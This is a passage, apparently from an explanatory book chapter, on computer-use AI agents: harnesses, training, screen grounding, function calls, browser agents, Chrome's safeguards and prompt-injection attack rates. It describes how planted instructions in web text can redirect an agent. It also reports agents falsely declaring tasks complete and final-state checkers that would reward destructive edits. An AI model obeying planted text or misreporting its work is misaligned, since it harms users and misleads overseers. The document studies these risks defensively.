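Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Master*, measured how much the available actions matter. They ran the same trained model on WeaveBench, whose tasks combine graphical applications with the command line, where users type instructions to the operating system. The model scored 6.6 with only a mouse and keyboard, 11.5 with only the command line, and 43.9 with both. The gap is so wide partly because of the kind of task, since on OSWorld 2.0 adding the command line mainly shortened the runs, by 43.8%.

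Giving a model more kinds of action doesn't always improve its results. When Qwen-CUA gained access to a command line on MyPCBench, a test involving a user's personal files and accounts, its average run fell from 63.6 turns to 49.1, but its score also fell, from 58.7 to 55.1. Its developers say the model hadn't fully learned when to switch to and from the command line.

Results on other kinds of work also depend on the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The model solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for the benchmark but 6.7% in a general-purpose one. *A²E* (2026) compared harnesses that all ran GPT-5.6 Sol. One harness ran out of time on a programming task and returned an empty answer.

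*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) shows why such comparisons need caution. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so a low score may reflect a poor connection. Agents also vary from run to run, so a fair comparison has to repeat each pairing of model and harness to see how much of the difference is chance. The paper found some real effects, but no harness was consistently best, and a harness that helped one model could hinder another.

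The agent is therefore the model and harness together. A company that names only the model its product uses leaves out much of what determines how the product will behave. Likewise, if an agent deletes a folder by mistake, the model may have chosen the command, but the harness made that command available and carried it out.

### Training a model to use a computer

A harness can't make up for a model that hasn't learned to use a computer. Ordinary language models are trained on many descriptions of software, but those descriptions don't teach them which pixel to click. Developers usually teach this skill in two stages, first by imitation and then by trial and error.

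For the first stage, *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 22,625 tasks that people had performed on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. A program recorded each person's screen, mouse and keyboard. A recording could contain thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so the team merged them into actions such as "click here" or "type this sentence", which left an average of 18.6 steps per task.

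The team paired each action with a screenshot taken just before it. For clicks, they used a screenshot from before the mouse began to move. Otherwise the pointer would already have been over the correct button, and the model could have learned to click wherever the pointer was.

One model trained on these pairs alone completed only 4.4% of OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. The team then had another model write the reasoning behind each step, including what had changed on screen and whether an earlier step had been a mistake. With this reasoning and other added data, their largest model reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, compared with 5.0% for the model they started from. The added data included about 8,000 runs by other AI systems, so the human recordings can't account for all of the improvement.

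Recordings of people using software they know well contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, because those people rarely get lost. If a model trained to imitate these recordings makes an unusual mistake, it may reach a screen unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes. It tries a task many times in simulated computers, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions from better attempts more likely. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides 32,112 such tasks, each with an instruction, a starting state and a program that checks the result. For the dentist task, the starting state would be a mock website for the surgery with a booking on Tuesday, and the program would check for a single booking on Thursday after two.

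The tasks use 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications. Real websites are unsuitable because they require logins, limit use, and can't be reset after each attempt. AI agents did most of the construction work. One created the starting state and an example of the finished state. Another wrote the checker without seeing how the first had reached the finished state, so the checker was less likely to test only for the first agent's method.

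The model attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the group's average score and s is its standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is then 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success gets A ≈ 1.73 and each failure gets A ≈ −0.58. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Every action in an attempt gets the same value, so a sensible click in a failed attempt also becomes less likely, and it takes many attempts for such errors to average out.

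Before training, Qwen-CUA's developers tried each task eight times and kept only those with at least one success and at least one failure. If all eight attempts have the same result, there is no difference between success and failure to learn from.

Wang, Lu and colleagues used 10,858 of their tasks to train two models. On OSWorld-Verified, the larger model's score rose from 62.2% to 72.6% and the smaller one's from 54.5% to 62.1%. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the models on 3,578 successful runs by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of human recordings. The smaller model scored about 53% after that step, so the gain came from the reinforcement learning. On WebArena, a browser benchmark with websites that weren't in the training data, the smaller model improved by only 3.7 points and the larger by 2.0.

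The models also began to batch predictable actions, such as opening the File menu, choosing "Export" and then "PDF", although nobody had set out to teach them this. Batching made their runs 33–45% shorter. They mostly left out actions with uncertain results. Wang, Lu and colleagues think the step limit led the models to batch, because attempts that finished in time scored better than attempts that ran out of steps.

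Later systems use more data. Yu and colleagues first trained a model on about 115,000 tasks, partly derived from online tutorial videos, and then on about 12,000 in a second stage. Its score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 54.6 to 80.2 overall. The second stage added about 15 points on each of two harder benchmarks.

All these gains depend on what the checkers can detect. CUA-Gym's checkers test only the final state, so they can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive one that ends with the same result. An agent that deleted the surgery's whole diary and typed it back in with one change could get full marks.

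### Where the loop breaks

A model may act on an out-of-date screenshot, as it did with the 2.30 slot. That did no harm because the website checked again before moving the booking. A slow payment page can cause more trouble. Google's sample harness waits up to five seconds for a page to load, then one more second before taking the screenshot. If the page takes longer, the screenshot may not show the effect of the model's click, and the model may click again. Batches increase the risk because the later actions in a batch rely on a screenshot taken before the first action.

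Agents can also lose track of a condition that the user set, which Reid and colleagues list among the common weaknesses of language models in long tasks. Sending the instruction again on every turn helps, but it doesn't ensure that the model gives "after two" enough weight 40 screens later. If the condition was on a page that the harness has since removed from the history, the model can't consult it. Wei, Ni and colleagues call the result "silent semantic drift", where each action looks reasonable but the agent is no longer doing what the user wanted. An agent that books 9 am on Thursday will go through the same screens as one that books 4 pm, without an error message.

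One remedy for an agent's mistakes is to check its work at important points. When a small program estimates that the agent has completed a meaningful part of the task, a stronger model compares the screen with the instruction. This takes less computation than checking every step, and it can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

The simple loop above ends when the model returns no action, so it can't distinguish a false report of completion from a true one. A considerable share of the failed runs that Wei, Ni and colleagues studied ended with a false report. A final screenshot may not reveal the error either, because it leaves out hidden state such as saved files. The test harness in *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tries to save the work at the end and then inspects the application's data directly. This is possible because every test task comes with its own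 checker, but a user's request for a new dentist's appointment doesn't.

Other failed runs continue until they reach a limit. The agent clicks a button that does nothing, sees the same screen and clicks again. For two small models that Wei, Ni and colleagues tested, failed runs were about 2.5 and 2.8 times as long as successful ones, with many more repeated actions. The loop rate that Lassiter and Bent proposed would capture much of this repetition but would miss an agent that keeps trying slightly different things without making progress.

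Giving an agent more steps doesn't necessarily fix a run that has gone wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did much better on OSWorld-Verified with 50 steps than with 15, but slightly worse with 100. They attributed this partly to agents' difficulty in noticing their own mistakes and deciding when to stop. A step limit caps the cost, but it can stop an agent partway through a task. It could leave a user with no appointment, for example, by stopping the agent after it has cancelled Tuesday's and before it has booked Thursday's.

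## How agents read a screen and operate it

On turn 9 of the dentist task, the agent had to find and press a button marked "Confirm". A harness can show the model that button as part of a screenshot, as an entry in a list or as a piece of the web page's code. It can then press the button with a simulated click. If the website offers a suitable function, the harness can call that function to move the appointment instead of pressing the button.

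### Three views of one button

A *screenshot* is a picture of what a person would see on the screen. It works for any program that draws on a display and keeps the colours and layout. But it contains only pixels, so the model has to recognise that a coloured rectangle with "Confirm" in it is a button.

An *accessibility tree* is a structured list of the items on a screen. Operating systems and browsers maintain it for screen readers, the programs that read a display aloud to blind users. Each entry gives an item's role, name and state, and usually its position.

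The *document object model*, or DOM, is the structure a browser builds from a web page's code. It holds every element of the page with its text and settings, including many elements that visitors don't see. Most desktop programs don't have one.

| Channel | What the model gets for the button | Approximate cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | A patch of pixels in a picture of the whole screen | 2,000 tokens for the whole screen | Anything off screen or behind another window |
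| Accessibility tree | `button "Confirm", enabled` | 10 tokens for this entry | Drawings, and the meaning of unlabelled icons |
| DOM | `<button type="submit" id="confirm-btn" class="btn btn-primary" data-slot="thu-1600">Confirm</button>` | 30 tokens for this element | Shapes drawn on a canvas, and how the page looks |

The screenshot figure comes from *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the other two are rough counts for the snippets in the table. A screenshot uses the same number of tokens however crowded the screen is, while text uses more as the page grows. At these rates, one screenshot uses as many tokens as 200 accessibility entries or about 65 DOM elements. A busy shopping page can have thousands of elements, so a harness that sends page code usually has to shorten it first.

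Some web applications draw everything on a *canvas*, a blank area that program code paints on. The DOM of an online drawing program might contain one canvas element and none of the circles and arrows drawn on it. If a developer gives a rubbish-bin icon no label, the accessibility tree lists it only as "button", though anyone looking at the screen can guess that it deletes something. A screenshot shows only what is visible in the window, while the DOM also includes a "Delete account" link three screens further down.

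Harnesses can combine these channels. Google's sample code sends the page's web address as text with every screenshot, and the testbed *MCPWorld* (2025) lets agents request screenshots or accessibility trees.

### From "press Confirm" to a pixel

*Grounding* means turning a description such as "press Confirm" into a position on the screen. If the model has an accessibility tree, it can name an entry and the harness will look up the position, but if it has only a screenshot, it has to supply the position itself.

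Suppose the button is 100 pixels wide and 40 high on a 1,440 by 900 screen. On Google's 1,000 by 1,000 grid, it covers about 69 by 44 positions, or roughly 3,000 out of a million. One step on the grid is less than two pixels, so rounding does little harm, and the hard part is locating the button.

Until recently, models were bad at locating items on a screen. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, recall that two years earlier, agents relied on either software that drew a numbered mark over each item, so the model could choose a number, or a separate grounding model that found the item's position. A single model can now write the coordinates as ordinary text. Developers could produce training data easily because the software behind an interface can report where each item is, so they only had to pair those positions with screenshots.

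Benchmarks usually score grounding by drawing a box around each target and counting the clicks that land inside it:

grounding accuracy = (clicks inside the target's box) / (number of instructions)

ScreenSpot-Pro, a widely used test, has 1,581 instructions for 23 professional desktop applications. A click five pixels outside the target's box scores zero, the same as a click on the far side of the screen. Researchers can also report the distance from the target, which separates near misses from distant ones. But distance doesn't show how much a miss matters, because a click five pixels too low may land on blank space or on a button marked "Cancel appointment".

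Grounding scores don't detect when a click lands in the right place but is still wrong. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a right-click where the task needed a left-click.

### Whether models understand what changed

After a click, the model has to work out from the next screenshot what the click did, and the evidence can be slight. Pillai and colleagues point out that a saved document and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) had already found that models could identify what buttons and menus do but struggled to tell what state a system was in or whether a task was complete.

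Desktop-Delta Bench, from July 2026, tests this skill without running an agent. People did office tasks on a Linux desktop while a program recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard. Reviewers then kept 2,013 of 3,209 candidate questions, discarding those without one defensible answer.

In 463 of the questions, the model had to put three shuffled screenshots in chronological order. In 105 of these, one screenshot came from a different recording, and the model had to spot it without being warned. With that possibility, there are twelve possible answers, so guessing would score 8.3%. The best scores among eight families of models were 65.1% on the ordinary sets and 65.7% on the sets with an unrelated screenshot. Models often repeated the order in which the screenshots appeared. Telling them what the task was improved their detection of the unrelated screenshot by 6.9 points but made them slightly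 worse at ordering the ordinary sets.

In the other 1,550 questions, models saw the screen one second before and one second after an action and had to identify the action. The best F1 score was 0.96 for clicks but only 0.76 for drags, though models that recognised a drag usually located it well. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.)

The ordering questions are harder than an agent's normal work in one respect, because the screenshots could be minutes apart and an agent normally knows which actions it took and in what order. So a score of 65% doesn't mean an agent misreads a third of its screens. Still, the models tested included leaders on task-completion benchmarks, so a model can finish many tasks without reliably following what happened along the way. It may be lucky, or the step it misread may not have mattered.

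### Clicks, taps and keystrokes

The harness acts on the screen by producing the same kinds of input as a mouse, keyboard or finger. Google's list of actions includes clicks, double-clicks, right-clicks, long presses and typing. The application needs no changes, because it responds to a simulated click much as it does to a real one.

One action can contain several inputs. In Google's sample code, typing into a field means clicking on it, selecting and deleting any existing text, entering the new text and sometimes pressing Enter. The code selects the old text with the Mac keyboard shortcut. Windows uses a different shortcut, so the same code might add the new text to the old there instead of replacing it.

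A mistake like that comes from the harness, although the failed task may look like the model's fault. To find such mistakes, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, built a program that records the mouse and keyboard inputs it receives and compares them with the intended ones. They found several errors in widely used tools.

### Commands and structured calls

A *shell* is a program that carries out typed commands. Desktop operating systems include shells, and an agent with access to one can rename 300 photographs with a single line. It can also write and run new programs, so there is no fixed list of what it can do. The user account's permissions and any sandbox limit its actions.

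A *structured call* is a request to a function that a program exposes by name, with the details filled in. In a demonstration of a page for booking consultations, from Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, an agent that reads the page has to make sense of more than 40 DOM elements, while an agent that uses structured calls sees three functions and books by sending a date, time, name and email address to one of them.

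The *Model Context Protocol*, or MCP, is a common format for such calls. A developer writes a small program called an MCP server that offers a list of functions. Each function has a name, a plain-language description and a *schema*, a formal statement of the inputs it accepts. The agent's harness fetches the list, the model chooses a function, and the result usually comes back as text. Anthropic released MCP in 2024, and it is now an open standard in everyday use.

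WebMCP is a proposal for web pages to register functions with the browser, so that an agent can get the list from the browser and call them. The browser runs each function in the open page, where the user has already logged in. *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide, says this saves developers from rebuilding the login and the user's data elsewhere, as they must with an ordinary MCP server, which bypasses the page. Developers can write the functions in JavaScript or, in a variant still being developed, add labels to a site's existing forms.

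These functions have drawbacks. According to Google (2026), an agent can't tell whether a site has any until it visits, and developers of complex sites will probably have to rework some of their code. The functions also disappear when the user closes the page.

MCP is established, but WebMCP is not yet a web standard. Its specification, *WebMCP*, is a draft by the Web Machine Learning Community Group. In June 2026 the group asked for architecture, privacy and security reviews and was moving the proposal into a formal working group, according to meeting notes from the web's main standards body, the W3C (2026). The architecture reviewers had not responded by 20 August, according to later W3C (2026) minutes.

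Chrome began a public trial of WebMCP with version 149. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) scheduled the trial to run until version 156, with release estimated for version 157. As of 5 November, Microsoft's Edge was also running a trial and the ChatGPT desktop app supported WebMCP, while the makers of Firefox and Safari were still discussing their positions.

### One errand by two routes

The agent took ten actions to move the dentist's appointment by clicking. Suppose the surgery's website instead offers functions to list a patient's appointments, list free times and move an appointment. The agent looks up the appointment, asks for Thursday's free times and requests 2.30 pm. The site returns an error because someone has just taken that slot. The agent asks for the free times again, requests 4 pm and looks up the appointment to check that it has moved. It makes six calls in total and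 never encounters the survey about the last visit.

Function calls should also be faster, because they return text and the agent doesn't have to wait for a screen to redraw. Aggarwal and colleagues report that agents working from screenshots typically wait two to three seconds between an action and the next screenshot. Ten clicks therefore take 20 to 30 seconds of waiting, plus the model's thinking time.

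The comparison is less one-sided on reliability. A function call can't misplace a click, and a request with a missing date should produce an error. But the agent then depends on the result the function returns. Fan and colleagues describe a find-and-replace function that can return "success" after replacing nothing, a failure the agent could catch by looking at the document.

Who does the engineering work depends on whether the agent clicks or calls functions. An agent that clicks requires no work from the surgery, but the AI developer pays to train a model that can cope with any website. If the agent calls functions, someone has to write and describe each one and keep it working when the booking system changes. App developers do similar work on phones to support Android's AppFunctions and Apple's App Intents.

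They also differ in who decides what the agent may do. An agent that clicks can do almost anything its logged-in user could do, unless the harness or the site stops it, while an agent that calls functions can do only what the surgery chose to offer. If the site has a function for listing free times but none for moving an appointment, the agent can find a free time but can't move the appointment to it. The surgery could also offer "move" without "cancel", so that the agent couldn't risk cancelling Tuesday's appointment before finding a place on Thursday.

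OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that a site's functions may expose features the page doesn't otherwise have, with new risks of data leaks and *prompt injection*, in which an agent mistakes text planted in its environment for instructions from its user. Google Chrome Labs promotes WebMCP as more secure than reading the page. Calling functions does let an agent skip a lot of page text in which someone could hide an instruction, but the model still reads the functions' descriptions and results, which the site also writes.

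The website itself labels which of its functions only read data. A demonstration browser extension from Google always trusts these labels, which is acceptable in a demonstration. OpenAI has ChatGPT review each call and the data it would send, and ask the user before purchases, deletions and other sensitive steps, regardless of the website's labels.

### Screens and calls in controlled tests

In 2025, researchers generally expected agents to work better through API calls than through the screen wherever calls were available. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) compared the two designs in nine respects. According to The Decoder's summary, API calls were more stable and efficient, but using the screen gave agents access to far more software. *AXIS* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed that agents try API calls first, because working through the screen was slow and unreliable.

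The most closely matched test since then gave a different result. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 440 tasks, such as renaming tracks in an audio editor, for 18 desktop applications. Every agent got the same instructions, starting state and final checks. Some agents worked only through the screen. Others used "skills", ready-made commands for each application, and could not touch the files in any other way. The commands ran in a shell, but under these rules they amounted to structured calls.

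| Model | Success by screen | Success by skills | Time by screen | Time by skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% | Not tested | 188 s |

Skills were faster than screen control for every model tested with both, but much less successful. This was mainly because the available skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. When Zhou and colleagues filled these gaps, the success rate with skills rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, above that of the best screen agent. They knew the checks when they made the repairs, so 69.3% is an upper limit on what better skills might achieve, and ordinary users should expect less.

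The two approaches also failed for different reasons. The team examined 80 failed attempts by agents using skills and traced 93.8% to missing or faulty skills. Screen agents failed because they got the sequence of steps wrong (61.3%) or couldn't find the right control (38.7%). Applications also do some of the work for anyone who uses their screens. For example, a drawing program may name a new shape automatically, but an agent that creates the shape by command has to choose a name, which the final check may reject.

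If coverage is the main problem, the gap should shrink when both routes offer the same operations. Aggarwal and Welleck tested this with Google's Gemini Flash models in November 2026. They built software for four tasks, including finding a way through a 3D building and marking objects in a video, and made the same operations available through either on-screen controls or text calls. Using the screen, the models scored higher on two tasks, by 1.3 and 1.4 points, and lower on the other two, by 1.2 and 4.0. This is good evidence that a capable model no longer loses much by clicking. But the software was new, and they had designed its screens for agents, which few companies have done.

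Many products let an agent either operate the screen or call functions, so it has to choose between them. Fan and colleagues tested two small models on 309 desktop tasks, running each task five times with the screen alone and five times with 120 functions added. With the functions, the success rate of a model that reasons before it acts rose from 30.5% to 34.5%, while that of a version of the same model without that reasoning fell from 25.4% to 19.5%. The version without reasoning ignored useful functions, made up function names and more often declared success too early. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the test can't prove that reasoning caused the different results.

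Even the better model used a function on only 55 of the 230 tasks where one could have helped. Functions applied to 16 of the 17 tasks in VLC, a media player, but the model never called one. Rewarding the model for calling functions during training raised their use in spreadsheet tasks from 3% to 33%, but the model didn't get more tasks right.

Calls can still save money when the model makes them. After a successful call, the result is already in the history as text, so the harness can often leave out the next screenshot. Fan and colleagues trained a model to work this way and also shortened its screenshot history. It scored 37.8% with about half as much input as the uncompressed setup, which always kept the last four screenshots and scored 33.0%. In the find-and-replace case, though, the missing screenshot would have shown the failure.

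### Where the time goes

Reported times for agents are hard to compare because a slow virtual machine can make a fast model look slow. In September 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues ran many agents on identical machines and timed each one from when it received its instruction until it finished or hit a limit. All of the agents worked through the screen. To keep costs down, the researchers used 50 OSWorld tasks that gave nearly the same ranking of agents as the full set.

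OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 90 seconds per task on these with its reasoning set to "low". On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, with reasoning set to "high", it averaged 914 seconds, or about 15 minutes. Models with similar scores could differ greatly in speed. The open-weight model Kimi K3 matched the score of one Astra setting on OSWorld but took 4.4 times as long.

Thinking less didn't always save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task on the "low" thinking setting and 268 on "medium", although it wrote more than twice as much text on "medium". It averaged 56 steps on "low" and 32.5 on "medium". On "low" it wasted turns, for instance by repeatedly trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations instead of typing it. Beyond a certain point, though, extra thinking is wasted. A later model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 91.6% on both settings but took twice as long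 on "medium".

Faster screenshots could also backfire. The team cut the delay between action and screenshot from seconds to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, which often didn't give the application enough time to respond. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window, but the window didn't appear in the screenshot until the next one, taken 5.8 seconds later with no action in between. Agents that asked for extra waits and screenshots lost the time they had gained, probably because nobody had trained them at that speed.

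### What the interface does to the action space

An agent can click in a million places on Google's grid, and what a click does depends on what is there at the time. The same click might open a search box on one page and pay for a holiday on the next. A harness therefore can't block payments by removing an action from a list. It has to recognise a "Pay" button on the screen, which is the same grounding problem the model has to solve, and it can make the same mistakes.

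With structured calls, the agent chooses from a short list of functions, each with a fixed purpose. A developer can remove the payment function and be fairly sure that the agent won't pay, provided that the remaining functions work as described. But the agent can't do anything the functions don't cover, and in Zhou and colleagues' test they didn't cover most of what the tasks required. A shell is open-ended like a screen, but each command can do far more than a click.

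If an agent has several ways to carry out a task, limiting one may have little effect. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may still be able to help through regular browsing when a website has no suitable function. If a dentist's website offers a function for moving appointments but none for cancelling them, an agent that can also click will still find the "Cancel" button on the page.

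## Agents in web browsers

The user had already logged in to the surgery's website when the agent moved the dentist's appointment. A website recognises a logged-in visitor by a *cookie*, a small piece of data it gives the browser after login. The browser sends the cookie back with every later request, and the site accepts it whether a person or an agent clicked. An agent in a browser that holds someone's cookies can therefore use that person's accounts without their passwords. How many accounts it can reach depends on whose browser it is using.

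### Three ways to give an agent a browser

A *remote browser* runs on the provider's computers. Google offers one to developers in preview. The developer's agent sends it commands to click, type or open a web address, and a person can watch its screen live. A remote browser normally starts empty, so the agent sees only the pages it opens there and has no logins until someone supplies one. With OpenAI's Operator, in 2025, users took over the remote browser to type their passwords, and it stored the resulting login cookies on OpenAI's computers rather than the users' own.

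An *extension* is a small program that a person adds to an ordinary browser. Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome began as an invite-only preview in August 2025 and later launched more widely. It acts in the user's own tabs and uses their cookies.

Other browsers come with an agent built in. Perplexity, an AI search company, released the Comet browser in 2025, and Google has added a feature called auto browse to Chrome. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's open tabs and company identity to log in to several suppliers' billing sites and collect the invoices. The ChatGPT desktop app seems to belong here too, since it can call functions inside a web page the user has open.

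| Kind | Examples | What the agent can see | Whose logins it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote browser | Google's cloud sandbox, OpenAI's Operator (2025) | Pages it opens in that browser | None at first, then any the user or developer supplies |
| Extension | Claude for Chrome | Pages in the user's browser that the extension has permission to read | The user's |
| Built-in agent | Comet, Chrome's auto browse, the ChatGPT desktop app | Open tabs, and anything else the browser's maker chooses to share with it | The user's |

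A browser on the user's own computer can still send data elsewhere. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the appeals judge Milan Smith (2026) describes how Comet's agent takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said that Comet stores login details only on the user's device. These statements can both be true, because Comet could keep a password on the device while sending screenshots of the pages that password unlocks.

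### How an agent carries information between sites

Browsers have long kept websites apart. They identify each site by its *origin*, which combines the protocol, the host name and the port number:

origin = (https, mail.example, 443)

Under the *same-origin policy*, code from one origin can't read pages from another unless that origin allows it. For example, a recipe site in one tab can't read the email in the next tab, even though the browser holds the cookies for both. Chrome adds *Site Isolation*, which runs different sites in separate processes so that a fault in one is less likely to expose another's data.

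An agent has to work across websites. If someone asks it to find an invoice in their email and pay it, the agent must read one site and type on another. Both pages go into the same history, so what the model types on the second site can depend on anything it read on the first. The browser's same-origin policy restricts how one website's code can access data from another, but it doesn't stop this transfer because the agent carries the information.

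People and agents both copy information between sites, but an agent might obey a line like "now forward your bank statements to this address" at the bottom of a recipe, which a person would ignore. Parker (2025) warns in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that an attacker who took control of an unrestricted agent could effectively get around Site Isolation. The danger is greatest in a browser where the user has already logged in to many sites.

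Suppose a user has logged in to 30 sites. An unrestricted agent could carry information from any of them to any other, which gives 30 × 29 = 870 possible routes. An agent in a remote browser with a single login has no routes between the user's accounts, but it also can't fetch an invoice from the user's email.

### Chrome's limits on sites and actions

Google's design for Chrome is meant to allow only the routes a task needs. For each task, a checking program approves a set of *read-only origins*, whose content the model may receive, and a set of *read-writable origins*, where the agent may also click and type. For "buy the ingredients in this recipe", the recipe site would be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. The user's email and bank would be in neither set, so only one of the 870 routes would remain, from the recipe site to the shop.

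The browser enforces part of this, so that part doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Chrome can withhold content from any origin the agent isn't allowed to read, including another company's advertisement inside an approved page. The model can propose a new site, but the checking program has to approve it, and that program is never given web content that might mislead it. Because a web address can carry private information, Chrome also allows the model to write only known, public addresses.

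A second model, the "User Alignment Critic", reviews each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered page text, and it checks only whether the action serves the user's goal. If it rejects an action, it sends the first model feedback for revising its plan. After repeated rejections, the agent can return control to the user.

Isolation also weakens the critic, because it has less information about the page than the model it checks. Suppose a user asks for a kettle, and a dishonest review leads the agent to choose an overpriced one. The critic would probably approve adding it to the basket, because that still fits the user's goal. Separating the sites wouldn't help, since the review and the basket are on the same site.

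Chrome has other safeguards for cases like this. A classifier checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. The model can't read the password. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message. Chrome applies the site list as a fixed rule, but the pause works only if Chrome recognises the purchase.

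The 2025 design went further than its first version, which tracked only the read-writable set. Google planned to adjust the limits after seeing how they affected real tasks. By August 2026, Berschadski described auto browse as including the critic, the site limits, a running log of the agent's steps, and labels in Chrome's history for pages the agent opened. In companies, the employee's access rules also apply to the agent, so it can't export a customer list if the employee can't. If the employee has that permission, the agent may be able to export the list even when its task has nothing to do with customers.

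### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's instructions and the agent's observations as one sequence of tokens, and it has to learn which words to follow and which only to read. Prompt injection exploits this difficulty by planting instructions in text the agent will read. The planted text may be on a malicious website, but Parker notes that it can also be in customer reviews or third-party content on a legitimate one. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's accounts, because the agent already has it.

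Developers train models to prefer the user's instructions and mark outside text as untrusted. This makes attacks less likely to work, but it is a learned tendency and doesn't guarantee anything. Developers therefore measure an *attack success rate*:

attack success rate = (attacks that succeeded) / (attacks tried)

The success rate of attacks depends heavily on where the agent works and how many times an attacker can try. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. On a graphical interface, with the model reasoning before it acted, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

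If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 17.8%, this reaches 78.6% after about eight attempts and practically 100% after 200. The measured figure was much lower, so in some cases nearly everything the attackers tried must have failed. In the other cases, a single-attempt rate badly understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

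Later results are much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rates for two related Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were 2.6% and 2.8%.

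Even with zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that agents meet. They aren't a random sample, because attackers will look for whatever the test left out. Anthropic had earlier reported a rate of about 1% for its Chrome extension with Opus 4.5, against an attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each environment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even that 1% as still a meaningful risk.

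In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when someone typed the attack into the chat but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second result matters more for a browser agent because nearly everything it reads is outside content.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports failure rates on computer tasks chosen to provoke many kinds of misbehaviour, so these aren't rates of prompt injection. Adding an automatic review of the model's actions reduced the failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

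In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), the programmer Simon Willison repeated his expectation that agents in browser extensions were "fatally flawed" and that nobody could build them safely. The latest rates suggest he was too pessimistic about how often attacks would succeed. His doubt about the design is harder to dismiss, since OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for an agent that compares products, but not for one that can move money out of a bank account.

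An agent in a browser changes websites through its actions, but the people who write those websites can also change what the agent does through the text it reads, even if they aren't attackers. A shop that labels one kettle "our top choice" may influence an agent much as it would influence a person, and there is no obvious point at which persuasion becomes prompt injection. An agent that works for hours without its user may therefore spend part of that time doing what somebody else wants.

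### How websites keep agents out

The oldest way to turn automated visitors away is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site they should not visit. Software can ignore the file, however. In August 2025, Amazon used its robots.txt to exclude automated visitors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

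A site can also block visitors outright, provided it can recognise them. The usual clue is the *user-agent string*, a line of text in which a browser states its name and version. An agent could use this line to announce itself. If it works inside an ordinary browser and sends that browser's usual line, the site sees what looks like another customer. (The "user agent" in the name is the browser, a usage much older than AI agents.)

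### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Comet's agent, called the Assistant, shopped there anyway. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if its user-agent string had shown that an agent was active. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

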